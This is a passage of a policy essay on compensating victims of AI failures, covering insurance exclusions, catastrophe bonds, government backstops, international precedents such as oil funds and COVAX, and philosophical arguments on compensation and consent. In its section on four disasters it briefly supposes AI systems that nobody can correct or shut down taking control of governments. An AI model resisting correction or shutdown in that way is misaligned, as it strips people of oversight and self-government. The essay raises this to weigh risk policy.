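Insurers have noticed the danger of correlated losses. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers cannot afford a single mistake by an AI developer that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Most older business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover AI losses that the insurer never charged for. The industry calls this silent cover, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that it accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents.

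Many insurers are now rewriting these policies. In January 2026, three standard exclusions for generative AI became available to American insurers. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third applies to injuries and damage from a company's products and finished work.

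CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions in 2026. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. With that wording, a company could lose its cover because someone suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the injury. In July 2026, the organization that writes the standard exclusions confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

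Insurers with permission to use an exclusion may not use it. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to apply it. Still, exclusions have continued to spread, and *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that most business customers have not checked what their policies still cover. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes the head of the largest insurance broker, who fears that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

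Two studies of the insurance gap reached quite different results. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business insurance and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products or exclusions. Where insurers had taken a public position, 53% of the combinations offered cover, 28% were unclear and 20% were exclusions. These results look more encouraging mainly because Leung and colleagues included specialist AI policies, which most businesses don't buy, and accepted insurers' advertising as evidence of cover. Even so, none of the products they studied covered the combined losses that one model's failure could cause across many insurers' customers.

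Exclusions protect an insurer's other customers, since a bankrupt insurer can't pay their claims for fires and car crashes either. But exclusions don't reduce the losses. If a small clinic's AI receptionist gives patients dangerous advice and the clinic's policy excludes AI, the clinic may be unable to pay a court judgment, leaving the patients to bear the loss.

### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds can raise money for compensation from investors, who have far more of it than insurers. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) explains how a bond for AI disasters could work. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the AI developer would pay them a return each year. If a defined disaster happened, some or all of the money would go toward compensation and the investors would lose it. Otherwise, they would get it back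 when the bond ended.

These bonds solve the problem of payers whose finances weaken in a disaster, because the money is already set aside and a crash in the developer's share price could not reduce it. But the bonds are expensive. Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand a return of 10% to 14%. At those rates, five developers each spending $10 million a year could raise a total of $350 million to $500 million. They think the market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Reti runs a company that measures AI risk, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, but even his higher figure is only 0.5% of a $1 trillion loss.

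Investors may also be reluctant because an AI disaster would probably lower the value of their other holdings on the same day. Hurricanes rarely affect the stock market, which is one reason people buy hurricane bonds. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but this would add to the cost.

The bond's terms would also have to define which event triggers payment. If the bond paid only after a court awarded damages, victims might wait for years. If it paid whenever a model was offline for 24 hours, it would pay quickly after an outage but give nothing to people injured by a model that kept running and gave bad advice. The bond could instead pay when total AI losses across the industry passed a set amount, but then a careful developer's bond might pay out because of a careless competitor. Leung and colleagues think the lack of an accepted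 trigger is why nobody has yet issued such a bond.

### Government backstops

Governments have usually stepped in when correlated losses became too large for insurers. Britain set up a terrorism insurance pool in 1993, after IRA bombs in London drove insurers out of the market. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after the September 11th attacks had the same effect.

The American law makes insurers offer terrorism cover to their business customers. If the Treasury secretary certifies an attack, each insurer pays a deductible worth 20% of the previous year's premiums for the covered kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses. An insurer with $5 billion in premiums and $3 billion in claims would pay the first $1 billion and $400 million of the rest, and the government would pay the other $1.6 billion.

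This system has kept terrorism insurance available, but it would only partly suit AI. It covers only insured losses, so if policies excluded AI, most victims would get nothing from it. The program also stops at $100 billion of insured losses a year, a tenth of the $1 trillion in the example. Insurers pay the government nothing in advance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the program a straight subsidy and cites evidence of moral hazard. Trout warns that a badly designed backstop could make moral hazard severe.

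CSIS prefers layered coverage like that in the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law. Private insurers might pay the first $500 million and an industry pool the next few tens of billions, with the government covering losses beyond that. But CSIS points out that Price-Anderson covers about a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of systems. The government would need a rule for deciding which losses came from the same failure.

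A vague rule could delay payment for years. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack spread around the world and damaged many companies, including the drug company Merck. Merck's insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war, and the dispute over about $1.4 billion was not settled until January 2024. CSIS therefore wants Congress to define an AI catastrophe in advance and name the official who would certify one.

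CSIS also argues that if AI proves easier to insure than CSIS fears, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. The government would make no cash payments in that case, but a promise to cover a $1 trillion loss that has a 0.1% chance of happening each year is worth $1 billion a year, even in years when nothing happens. If developers don't pay for that protection, taxpayers give it to them for free. Leung and colleagues expect a government program to come last among the possible remedies, because no disaster has yet forced lawmakers to act.

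### The government as insurer of last resort

Trout argues that taxpayers are exposed whether or not Congress creates a program. After a large enough disaster, a government will help the victims and probably rescue important companies, and nobody would believe a promise not to. Trout concludes that the government should admit this and charge developers for it. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to join and pay the risk-based fee derived from the survey of experts. In return, the government would cover the developer's liability for losses that private insurers can't handle.

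This would be better for victims than Price-Anderson's promise that Congress will consider the matter, because the government would have agreed beforehand to pay. It would also avoid the main weakness of the terrorism program, since developers would pay in advance.

But Trout would have the government spend the fees on AI programs, including safety research, rather than save them for victims. The government would use a formula that rewards projects several developers support. Under the usual version of this formula, if four developers each gave a project $1 million, the government would add $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing. This could be a good use of the money, because $1 billion a year might prevent a disaster but could never cover the damage from one. However, victims would depend entirely on the government's ability to borrow after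 the event.

The United States could probably borrow $1 trillion, since it borrowed more than that during the pandemic. Borrowing would be much harder if the disaster also stopped businesses from earning money and paying tax, or made lenders doubt they would be repaid. Trout accepts that governments are judgment-proof too when a risk threatens human survival. For smaller disasters, a government can spread the bill over several decades of taxes, as Japan is trying to do with Fukushima.

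## What happens when the victims live in other countries?

When a government borrows to compensate victims, its taxpayers repay the debt, and they may not want to pay for people injured abroad. But many of an AI system's victims could live outside the developer's country. Suppose an American developer publishes a model for anyone to download. A company in Singapore turns it into a medical chatbot, which becomes popular in Ghana. The chatbot recommends far too much of a common painkiller, and 400 Ghanaians suffer liver damage.

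### Which court, which law and whose fund?

The patients could sue in Ghana, where the injuries happened, and the court would probably apply Ghanaian law. Collecting the money would be harder. If neither company had an office or a bank account in Ghana, the patients would have to ask a court in Singapore or California to enforce the judgment. That court could refuse if it thought the Ghanaian court had no authority over the company. A developer that only put a model on a website could argue that it never did business in Ghana.

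In a similar example from *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a Southeast Asian firm builds a medical chatbot on Meta's Llama model. The firm's liability is fairly clear where it operates, but the foreign developer's liability is unsettled.

The patients could sue in California instead, but American courts can dismiss a case if another country is a more suitable place to hear it. In 1984 a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and an American judge sent the victims' cases to India. The Indian government settled all the cases in 1989 for $470 million. The Bhopal victims at least had a plant in their own country and a government willing to sue for them.

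A foreign lawsuit may cost a single victim more than they could win. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but the claim never went ahead.

The EU's new product liability directive deals with part of this problem. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative inside it. Ghana could pass a similar law, but a chatbot that people open in a web browser has no importer, and a small country would find it harder than the EU would to make foreign companies appoint a representative.

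A national fund would probably not help the patients either. The American vaccine program generally covers only shots given in the United States. The September 11th fund paid the families of foreign citizens, but for deaths on American soil. If 100 million of a chatbot's 500 million users were American, an American fund with the same limits would leave out four of every five users. A levy on the developer's worldwide revenue would make this worse, because foreign subscribers would help pay for a fund they could not use. Ghana could set up its own fund, but it has no frontier developers to charge, so Ghanaian taxpayers would probably have to compensate people harmed by foreign companies' mistakes.

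### Nuclear treaties and the fallout from Chernobyl

Two treaties from the 1960s set rules for compensating people harmed by a nuclear accident in another country. The Paris Convention covers mainly western Europe, while the Vienna Convention is open to countries everywhere. Under both, victims can claim only against the plant's operator and don't have to prove fault. They normally sue in the country where the accident happened. Its courts must not favor their own citizens, and other member countries must enforce the judgment.

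The Paris system, with a supplementary treaty signed in Brussels, provides compensation in three layers. The operator's insurance provides at least €700 million, the operator's government adds €500 million, and the member governments together add €300 million. The Vienna Convention leaves countries more freedom to set their own limits. Under the current Paris rules, people have ten years to claim for property damage and thirty for injuries.

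None of this helped the foreign victims of Chernobyl in 1986. The Soviet Union had joined neither treaty, and it paid other countries nothing. Britain restricted sheep sales on nearly 10,000 farms and did not lift the last restrictions until 2012. It compensated its own farmers at £1.30 a sheep. Sweden compensated reindeer herders for meat too radioactive to sell. Several governments considered a claim against the Soviet Union, but none formally made one, and Soviet officials said that the foreign precautions had been excessive. Other countries and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development later spent about €2 billion on making the site safer.

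Membership in the Vienna Convention might not have made much difference. The convention then let a country limit its operator's liability to $5 million at the 1963 gold price, or roughly $50 million in 1986. It also worked separately from the Paris Convention, so an operator in a Paris country did not automatically owe anything to victims in a Vienna country. Governments linked the two treaties in 1988.

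A third treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, was adopted in 1997 and took effect in 2015. Its members, including the United States and Japan, promise to contribute to a common fund after a large accident, mainly in proportion to their nuclear capacity. Half of the fund is reserved for victims outside the country where the accident happened. But France, Russia and China have not joined, and the fund would raise well under $300 million. No major accident has yet led to payments under any of the three nuclear treaties. Japan had not joined any of them when the Fukushima accident happened.

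The rule that claims must be brought where the accident happened would work badly for AI. A reactor accident happens in one place, usually near most of its victims. If the chatbot's accident were treated as having happened in California, where the developer trained the model, 400 Ghanaians would have to bring their claims there.

### A Soviet satellite in Canada

In January 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and cleanup. Both countries had joined the Space Liability Convention of 1972, which makes governments pay for damage their space objects cause on the ground, even if they were not at fault. Canada claimed about C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about 21% of what Canada had spent, without admitting liability.

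Canada's claim against the Soviet Union over debris from the satellite Cosmos 954 is still the only one a government has formally made under the Space Liability Convention. Blame was easy to establish because the Soviet Union had launched the satellite. Nobody was hurt, so the settlement is little guide to how the convention would treat injured people. Only governments can claim, so a victim may get nothing if their government does not want to quarrel with a powerful country.

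The convention also makes governments liable for damage caused by private launches. The United States could have to pay for its launch companies' accidents abroad, so it requires them to carry insurance. A similar treaty for AI would give the American government a strong reason to require insurance from its developers. Under such a treaty, the 400 patients would depend on Ghana to bring their claim, and Ghana would have to show whose model the chatbot used.

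### Why the oil funds have paid more

The international oil pollution funds have a much longer record of paying victims. Governments began building the system after the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off England in 1967. A tanker's owner is strictly liable for a spill, up to a limit based on the ship's size, and must carry insurance. If the damage exceeds that limit, an international fund pays the excess, up to a cap on total compensation of about $280 million per spill. Roughly thirty countries belong to a further fund that raises the cap to about $1 billion.

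The international oil spill funds get their money from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea in a member country. A government can measure those deliveries and collect from companies on its own territory, even if the ship that caused the spill belongs to a foreign owner with no other assets. Fishermen and hotel owners can claim directly from the funds. If they disagree with a decision, they can sue at home, because cases are heard in the country where the pollution occurred. Since 1978 the funds have dealt with more than 150 spills and paid roughly £750 million.

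The international system for compensating oil spill victims has run short of money. When the tanker Prestige sank off Spain in 2002, the system could provide only about €172 million, roughly 12% of the damage, which Spanish courts later put at more than €1.4 billion. Governments created a supplementary fund in response to spills of this size.

The United States is not a member of the international oil spill compensation system and has its own fund. The international system works without it because importers in other countries provide enough money.

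### Vaccine injuries in 92 poorer countries

COVAX, which supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, set up a no-fault compensation fund that is the closest precedent for compensating the Ghanaian patients. Manufacturers could not buy ordinary insurance for side effects until they had extensive safety data, so they required governments to cover any claims against them. WHO's *COVAX No-Fault Compensation Program* explains that this could have overstrained poorer countries' health budgets and delayed vaccination. A fund would reduce lawsuits and therefore the amount those governments might owe.

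The COVAX no-fault compensation program covered people in 92 economies, including refugees, if a vaccine from COVAX killed them or left them with a permanent impairment. It did not cover doses that a country had bought itself or been given by another government, so one person could claim while a neighbor with the same injury from the same vaccine could not.

Applicants paid no fee but needed evidence from a registered health professional. They had to show that the vaccine was the most probable cause of the injury, according to the University of Oxford's *COVAX (WHO) Covid Vaccine NFCS*, a summary of the program's rules. A private company, ESIS, ran the program and appointed panels of nurses to decide claims. Doctors joined the nurses for appeals. Claimants had to choose between the program and a lawsuit.

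The award for a death was twelve times the yearly economic output per person in the claimant's country. For an impairment, the program multiplied that sum by a factor between 0.1 and 1.5.

| Injury | Factor | Output of $1,000 per person | Output of $5,000 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.0 | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| Impairment of 75% or more | 1.5 | $18,000 | $90,000 |
| Impairment of 50% to 75% | 1.0 | $12,000 | $60,000 |
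| Impairment of 25% to 50% | 0.5 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| Impairment of 10% to 25% | 0.25 | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| Impairment below 10% | 0.1 | $1,200 | $6,000 |

The program also paid $100 for each day in hospital, up to 60 days, in every country. In the poorer country in the table, the maximum hospital payment of $6,000 would be half the payment for a death.

WHO defends the formula as fair because it reflects the local cost of living. The formula also helps families replace lost income and lets a limited fund compensate more people. But an AI fund that used this formula and charged developers for their expected claims would charge them much less for an injury in a poor country than for the same injury in a rich one. Developers would then save less by preventing injuries in poor countries, for example by testing a medical chatbot in local languages.

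The program was funded by a levy of $0.10 a dose, which COVAX's donors paid. Gavi's *COVAX Facility and COVAX AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study Annexes*, an outside evaluation of COVAX, reports that $135 million was set aside for the first 18 months. Insurance added to this amount, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *150 million made available for COVID-19 vaccine adverse event compensation scheme*. The evaluation found that the manufacturers' lawyers had demanded the program, so donors paid to protect the companies from lawsuits.

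### Almost nobody claimed

COVAX supplied 1.75 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine. By May 31, 2024, its compensation program had received 172 applications or enquiries and could connect only 23 to a COVAX dose, according to the University of Oxford's *NFCS KPI Summary* (2024). Some of the others didn't include enough information to tell. Britain's vaccine injury scheme received about 21 claims for every million doses of COVID-19 vaccine. At that rate, COVAX's program would have received almost 37,000 claims.

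The program has paid very few people. The evaluation reported "a handful of pay-outs" by January 2022, and the acceptance rate in the Oxford figures implies one or two successful claims by the end of that year. The program does not publish the amounts of its awards, but a few awards under its formula would use only a tiny part of $135 million. Two similar programs, one run for the African Union and one by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, had received no claims by early 2024.

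The rarity of serious side effects can't explain so large a gap with Britain. Many people probably never knew they could claim. COVAX left publicity to national governments, and the evaluation suggests that governments were slow to promote a program that covered only some of their vaccines. Even officials could be confused. According to Gyurko, Uberti and Macleod (2026), in *Policy Briefing*, Jamaica's health minister reportedly said in August 2021 that Jamaicans could get compensation, and a week later that the country had no such program. Jamaica had joined the African Union's program that June.

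In Estonia's new national scheme, by contrast, citizens could claim by pressing a button on the website that already held their medical records, and they claimed at a higher rate than people in any other country the Oxford researchers studied. An AI company could similarly use its chatbot to tell users about a fund in their own language and attach the relevant conversation to their claim. This would not reach people harmed by a system they had never used.

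The program also took a lot of work to set up. Schemes that cover several countries usually rely on contracts, probably because coordinating laws across legal systems is difficult. Even so, the evaluation found that some countries had to pass legislation before they could receive vaccines, which may have delayed deliveries. Few manufacturers would waive their demand that aid agencies cover claims against them, and the agencies could not promise to do so. This is the main reason people give for the failure of COVAX's reserve for refugees and others whom national programs missed. The reserve aimed to reach 35 million people but delivered only 1.6 million doses. Many refugees never got the vaccine, although they were eligible for compensation.

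Gavi's evaluators thought COVAX could have passed the vaccines through a UN agency, as happened in the 2009 flu pandemic, so that the agency's legal immunity would shield manufacturers. Gyurko and colleagues point to Haiti, where UN peacekeepers brought in cholera after the 2010 earthquake. The UN used its immunity to defeat the victims' lawsuits and did not provide the alternative way of settling claims that its own rules require. After that, governments had good reason to doubt that the UN would compensate people for vaccine injuries. The vaccine industry's trade association, which had pressed for protection from claims, funded the Oxford research, though the researchers are quite critical of how several schemes treat claimants.

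The program covered doses allocated for delivery through COVAX up to June 30, 2023. Applications close on June 30, 2027, or earlier for some vaccines. The African Union's program stopped taking applications in August 2026.

### Four kinds of cross-border harm

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Ha-Chi Tran, January 2026) examines which of these models might suit AI. It sorts risks by how complex they are and how long they take to deal with, using a method from the political scientist Louis Pauly.

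| Risk | Example | Existing response | Problem across borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and fast | Bad advice from a chatbot | Private insurance, vaccine injury funds | Poorer countries may lack insurers and strong courts |
| Simple and slow | A nuclear accident | Layers of private and public money | Countries differ in what they can afford |
| Complex and fast | A financial crash, or an attack on power grids | Emergency action through bodies such as the International Monetary Fund | Governments may act alone |
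| Complex and slow | Environmental damage, or the gradual spread of false information | International agreements | Each country waits for others to pay |

Compensation funds work best for harms where officials can identify the victims and measure their losses. The International Monetary Fund lends to governments in financial trouble and does not pay injured people, so it offers a model for limiting a disaster but not for compensating its victims. Environmental agreements have had trouble getting countries to pay for damage that builds slowly and is spread widely.

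Tran accepts that AI does not fit neatly into one row. A single model could give one person bad medical advice, help shut down a power grid, and slowly make public information less reliable. The table is therefore more useful for sorting claims than for sorting AI systems.

Tran credits the international vaccine programs with rapid and predictable compensation, even in conflict zones. The programs' rules provided for this, but the claims record does not support the view that it happened. One program accepted only one or two claims from 1.75 billion doses, which is too few to show much about how well the rules worked.

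The paper is more skeptical about using public money for AI. Vaccination protects the whole community, but private companies develop most AI for profit, and a public fund could leave them with the gains while taxpayers covered the losses. Companies might then take less care, and countries might compete to offer them the weakest rules. Tran sees a better case for public money where a government runs the AI system or benefits directly from the risk, as in the supervised trials that Tran's earlier proposal covered.

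Tran also suggests that slow government action after an AI incident may do less damage than in a pandemic or a financial crisis. That is probably true of most chatbot injuries, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's own examples of attacks on critical infrastructure, where a delay of days could be very harmful.

The other main reason for doubt is rivalry between governments. The United States and China are competing to lead in AI, and each may prefer to leave foreigners with the cost of accidents rather than slow down its own companies. Careful countries may also refuse to pay for careless ones, as some did in negotiations over nuclear liability. Even if governments agreed to make one company liable, as the nuclear treaties do, they would have to choose which one. In the Ghanaian case, the company in Singapore is easier to find but might be a startup too small to pay.

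The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted the space treaty during the Cold War, which shows that rivals can sometimes agree. But both launched satellites, either could suffer damage from the other's, and large claims seemed unlikely. Most countries have no frontier AI developer, so for them an AI treaty would be a way to protect their people, while for the United States and China it would mainly expose their companies to possible claims.

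### What AI shares with the schemes that worked

The oil funds could pay victims because they had identifiable payers, a trade that members wanted to continue, and an event everyone could recognize. COVAX had the first two, since donors financed the levy and every covered dose passed through one supplier. But it had no clear event to prompt a claim, because an illness after vaccination may have another cause.

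It is mostly clear who would pay for AI harms, because three developers supply most of the models that businesses use. Models that people download and run themselves are an exception.

Countries that buy AI services also have some influence over the companies that sell them. A government could require these companies to pay into a fund in order to do business there, as the oil system does for companies that receive oil. Ghana might be too small to insist on this alone, but African countries bought vaccines together during the pandemic and could also negotiate with AI companies together.

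A clear trigger for compensation is harder to find for AI harms than for oil spills. An oil slick is evidence of a spill, and the oil can often be traced to a ship. Liver damage does not show that a chatbot gave bad advice, and the company that holds the chat log may be in another country. A break-in by an AI agent might go unnoticed for months.

Countries that buy AI services could copy the oil-spill funds for injuries with good records, without waiting for the United States or China to join. If companies sold $40 billion of AI services a year in the member countries, a 0.5% levy would raise $200 million, enough for 4,000 awards of $50,000. The Singapore company would pay the levy on its sales in Ghana, and the patients could claim there. If the company gave the chatbot away, the members would have to base its levy on the number of users instead.

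## Can a promise of compensation justify a risk too large to compensate?

The Ghanaian patients could collect from an international fund because they would be alive to file claims, the companies paying the levy would still be in business, banks and courts would be working, and the money could buy medical care. Any compensation needs a surviving claimant and payer, institutions that can transfer the money, and something for sale that makes up for the loss. The worst AI disasters could remove some or all of these.

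### Four disasters

Suppose an AI-assisted attack on a chemical plant kills 10,000 people and ruins much of a city. Survivors and bereaved families can file claims, the national government can borrow, courts elsewhere stay open, and builders can replace the houses. Even if the fund runs short, a partial payment is still worth having, although the people who died receive nothing.

Suppose an engineered pandemic kills half the people in every country. The survivors have claims, but the companies and taxpayers who were supposed to pay have suffered similar losses. Compensation normally moves goods from people who escaped a disaster to people who didn't, and here almost nobody escaped. If harvests have halved, paying every survivor $50,000 will raise the price of food without producing any more of it. Stores of grain, seed and medicine would help survivors more than money.

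People could also permanently lose control of AI. Systems that nobody can correct or shut down might run governments and the economy. Everyone might survive, and some might get richer. But people could sue the developer only if the AI systems let the courts work, and no payment would restore their power to change how they are governed.

Extinction would leave no claimant, payer, court or shop. A fund with ten times as much money would be no more use.

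| Disaster | Claimant survives? | Payer survives? | Institutions work? | Can goods make up for the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruined city | Yes, except the dead | Usually | Yes | For property and income, but not for deaths |
| Global collapse | Some do | Probably not | Few, if any | Only partly, because goods are scarce |
| Permanent loss of control | Probably | Perhaps | Only if the AI systems allow it | Not for lost freedom |
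| Extinction | No | No | No | No |

### What money can replace

The political philosopher Robert Goodin distinguishes two kinds of compensation. Means-replacing compensation gives people another way to pursue the same ends, as when a man who has lost a leg uses an artificial one to get to the places he used to walk to. Ends-displacing compensation gives them different ends to pursue. Sending a widow on a Mediterranean cruise is an example, because even if it made her as happy as before, the pleasure would be different from the one she lost.

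In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), Goodin observes that public programs mostly try to replace the means people have lost. In the late 1970s, Oxford researchers studied 18 kinds of financial support for ill and injured people in Britain. Only four or five paid anything for pain or lost faculties, and the sums were usually small.

Goodin thinks the distinction explains why a government can sometimes wrong people even if it compensates them. If it takes your car and gives you an identical one, you can carry on as before, but if it destroys something irreplaceable and gives you money, it forces you to build your life around something else. That disrupts the plans that hold your life together and overrides your right to choose them. Goodin compares this to someone selling your house without asking you and then pointing out that they got an excellent price.

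He still thinks governments should pay for irreplaceable losses that have already happened. But the payment can't justify causing such losses deliberately. For example, a government should compensate the widow of a soldier killed by a sniper, but should not use the size of her payment to decide whether flak jackets are worth buying.

The September 11th fund paid for both kinds of loss, though neither payment compensated the person who had died. The payments for lost earnings replaced means, since families could use them to keep paying their bills. The standard $250,000 for pain and grief could only give families something different from what they had lost.

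Lost political freedom is just as hard to replace. *The Irreplaceability of Place* applies Goodin's distinction to residents of small island states who lose their homeland, and argues that both kinds of compensation fail. Offering them other goods may add to the harm. People who had lost control of their government to AI would be in a similar position. To replace their means, someone would have to give them another way to make and change laws, which is what they had lost. A generous income would let them pursue other things, but it might also serve to keep them from protesting against the new system.

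Goodin accepts that large benefits or other good reasons can justify a policy even if its victims can't be fully compensated. He also leaves open whether people may impose a small risk of an irreplaceable loss, as every driver does.

### Can compensation stand in for consent?

Most people exposed to the risks of frontier AI never agreed to them. Someone could argue that a promise of compensation makes up for this:

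1. Nobody can ask everyone's permission before starting a useful but risky activity.
2. Anyone who imposes an unusual, one-sided risk on other people owes compensation to those it harms.
3. A person who receives full compensation is no worse off, and so has no complaint.
4. If the disaster happens, the victims will receive the compensation.

If all this is true, a developer that promises compensation may impose the risk without asking.

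The law sometimes accepts payment instead of permission because nobody can ask everyone who might be affected. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) give the classic explanation in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. Under a property rule, someone who wants your house must offer a price you accept. Under a liability rule, they can take it without your agreement if they pay a price set by the state. A right is inalienable if the law forbids you to sell it.

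In one of their examples, 100,000 townspeople would each pay $100 for a park, or $10 million in total. The land has 1,000 owners, who value their plots at $8,000 each, or $8 million in total. Everyone could gain from a sale, but owners may hold out for a larger share of the $2 million difference until the deal collapses. The state can avoid this by setting the price and forcing the sale. Accidents raise a similar problem, because a driver can't bargain in advance with everyone he might hit.

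But a developer trains a dangerous model deliberately, after months of planning, which gives a legislature time to debate whether to allow it. A liability rule also needs a believable price for the harm. Calabresi and Melamed admit that an official price may be too low for an owner who loves his land. They conclude that when a sale harms other people in a way that nobody can acceptably measure in money, the state must either ignore the harm or forbid the sale. They were thinking of harms such as the distress of seeing someone sold into slavery, but extinction is at least as hard to price.

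A defender of the argument can reply that a vote isn't individual consent either. People who lose the vote or live abroad still haven't agreed to the risk, and compensation at least offers them something. That is a good reason to combine a public decision with compensation, but it doesn't justify letting a developer decide alone.

**One-sided risks create a duty to compensate.** Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, bases liability on whether people impose similar risks on each other. Two drivers on the same road endanger each other about equally, but a pilot who flies over a farmhouse endangers a farmer who poses no comparable risk to the pilot. On this view, the farmer has a claim if the plane crashes into his house, even if the pilot was careful. Trout points out that after an AI catastrophe, the developer would clearly have imposed far more risk on the victims than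 they had imposed on it.

*Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate* (Slavny, 2014) finds no convincing moral reason to focus on whether risks are one-sided. It argues that who could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity matter more. The farmer's claim might look weaker if he had knowingly built his house beside a runway and flew from it every week.

For frontier AI, both considerations mostly favor the victims. Even someone who has never used a chatbot can't avoid the risk of an engineered pandemic, and a developer's shareholders stand to gain far more from its models than she does. If AI produced cheap cures for common diseases, she would benefit too, and her claim would be somewhat weaker. But even a clear duty to compensate her doesn't imply that the developer may impose the risk as long as it pays, just as a burglar's duty to compensate his victims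 doesn't make burglary permissible.

**A person who is fully compensated has no complaint.** In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) defines full compensation as whatever makes a person no worse off than they would otherwise have been. He then asks why people shouldn't be free to do anything to each other if they pay it.

One of his answers is that whoever acts without asking and only compensates you afterward keeps all the gains. Suppose a company would pay up to $1 million to use your land, and you would accept $100,000. If it uses the land without asking and then pays you $100,000, it keeps the $900,000 gain. If it had asked first, you could have bargained for a share.

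Fear is another reason. If a stranger said he might break your arm next month and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would probably spend the month afraid. He could pay his victims extra for their fear, but the people he threatened and didn't injure would get nothing for theirs. In the same way, a fund that pays only for injuries gives nothing to people who spend years afraid of an AI catastrophe that never happens. Nozick also objects that a system that permits harm as long as victims are compensated uses people as means to other people's ends.

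Paying everyone exposed to a risk, not just those it harms, would partly solve this problem. Nozick suggests this may be the next best option if nobody can compensate a person for dying. Workers in dangerous jobs already get something similar through higher wages.

Suppose people would accept $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death, which implies a value of $10 million per life. A developer whose model created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction would then owe 8 billion people a total of $80 billion. The largest developers might be able to pay that. If the chance were one in 1,000, the developer would owe each person $10,000 at the same rate, or $80 trillion in total, which is about two-thirds of the world's yearly output.

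But nobody can turn down a risk of extinction the way a worker can turn down a dangerous job. Some people would refuse the risk at any price. Goodin describes a survey for a proposed third London airport in which 8% of residents said no sum would compensate them for moving, even though only their homes were at stake. The $10 also covers only a person's own death, not the deaths of her children or the loss of everything she hoped would outlast her. Children can't consent at all, and Nozick notes that those who die from the risks adults impose never get to benefit from imposing such risks themselves.

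Money may not be enough even for losses it can cover. Hayenhjelm writes in *A compensação como reparação moral e como justificação moral dos riscos* that the dominant view among philosophers is that compensation can't fully repair a moral wrong without punishment or an apology. Hayenhjelm also explores whether a payment can itself express an apology. That seems unlikely if a company promises the payment in advance and then takes the risk anyway.

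Victims of many accidents can be compensated at least in part, but nobody could keep a promise to pay victims after extinction. Nozick pointed out that if people may cause an injury only on condition that they compensate for it, and nobody can compensate for it, then in effect they may not cause it. Anyone who relies on compensation to excuse a risk of extinction has therefore given a reason to forbid that risk.

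The best argument for accepting a risk too large to compensate depends on the activity's usefulness, so a promise of compensation adds nothing to it. The chance of harm may be tiny, and society allows activities that sometimes kill people. Nozick observes that running trains can expose a passerby to as much danger as forcing him to play Russian roulette with a many-chambered gun. People accept the trains because they are useful, and that may also be a good reason to accept some AI risks. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Duke Power* doesn't show that a promise of compensation can justify such a risk, because it settled only what the Constitution allows.

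Nozick also considers whether the law may stop people from risking harm they couldn't pay for. He worries that such bans could go too far, because some people with epilepsy would drive all their lives without hurting anyone. He thinks those who gain safety from a driving ban should help pay for taxis or a chauffeur for the people banned. But he sees no need to compensate a factory owner whom the law bars from using a very dangerous process. A developer barred from training a particular model would be much more like the factory owner, since it could still sell its other products.

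### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. They can't file claims, and nobody can ask for their consent. In asbestos bankruptcies, American courts appoint a representative for people who will fall ill later. But most of those people are already alive, and their existence doesn't depend on what the court decides.

Nozick's definition of full compensation may leave out people born after a disaster. A girl might be born into poverty in 2070 because an AI disaster wrecked the world economy in 2040. Without the disaster, her parents would probably never have met, and she would not exist. If her life is worth living, the disaster has not made her worse off, so by Nozick's definition she has no loss to compensate. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem.

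A fund could avoid the problem by using a different baseline. Goodin points out that governments that help people born blind aim to give them a normal standard of living, since they never had any sight to lose. A fund could similarly support anyone whose living standard fell below a set level after a collapse, if it still had money or food to give them. It could not help after extinction, because nobody would be left to support.

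Philosophers disagree about whether it wrongs people to prevent them from existing. A permanent loss of human control would more clearly wrong later generations, because they would exist and live with the result. If everyone alive today accepted $10 for that risk, they would keep the money while risking their descendants' freedom.

### Do small payments make a large risk acceptable?

Suppose AI developers pay $200 million a year into a fund for people injured by chatbots, and their work also creates a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year. The developers might defend all of their work, including the extinction risk, by pointing out that the fund pays everyone who suffers an ordinary injury.

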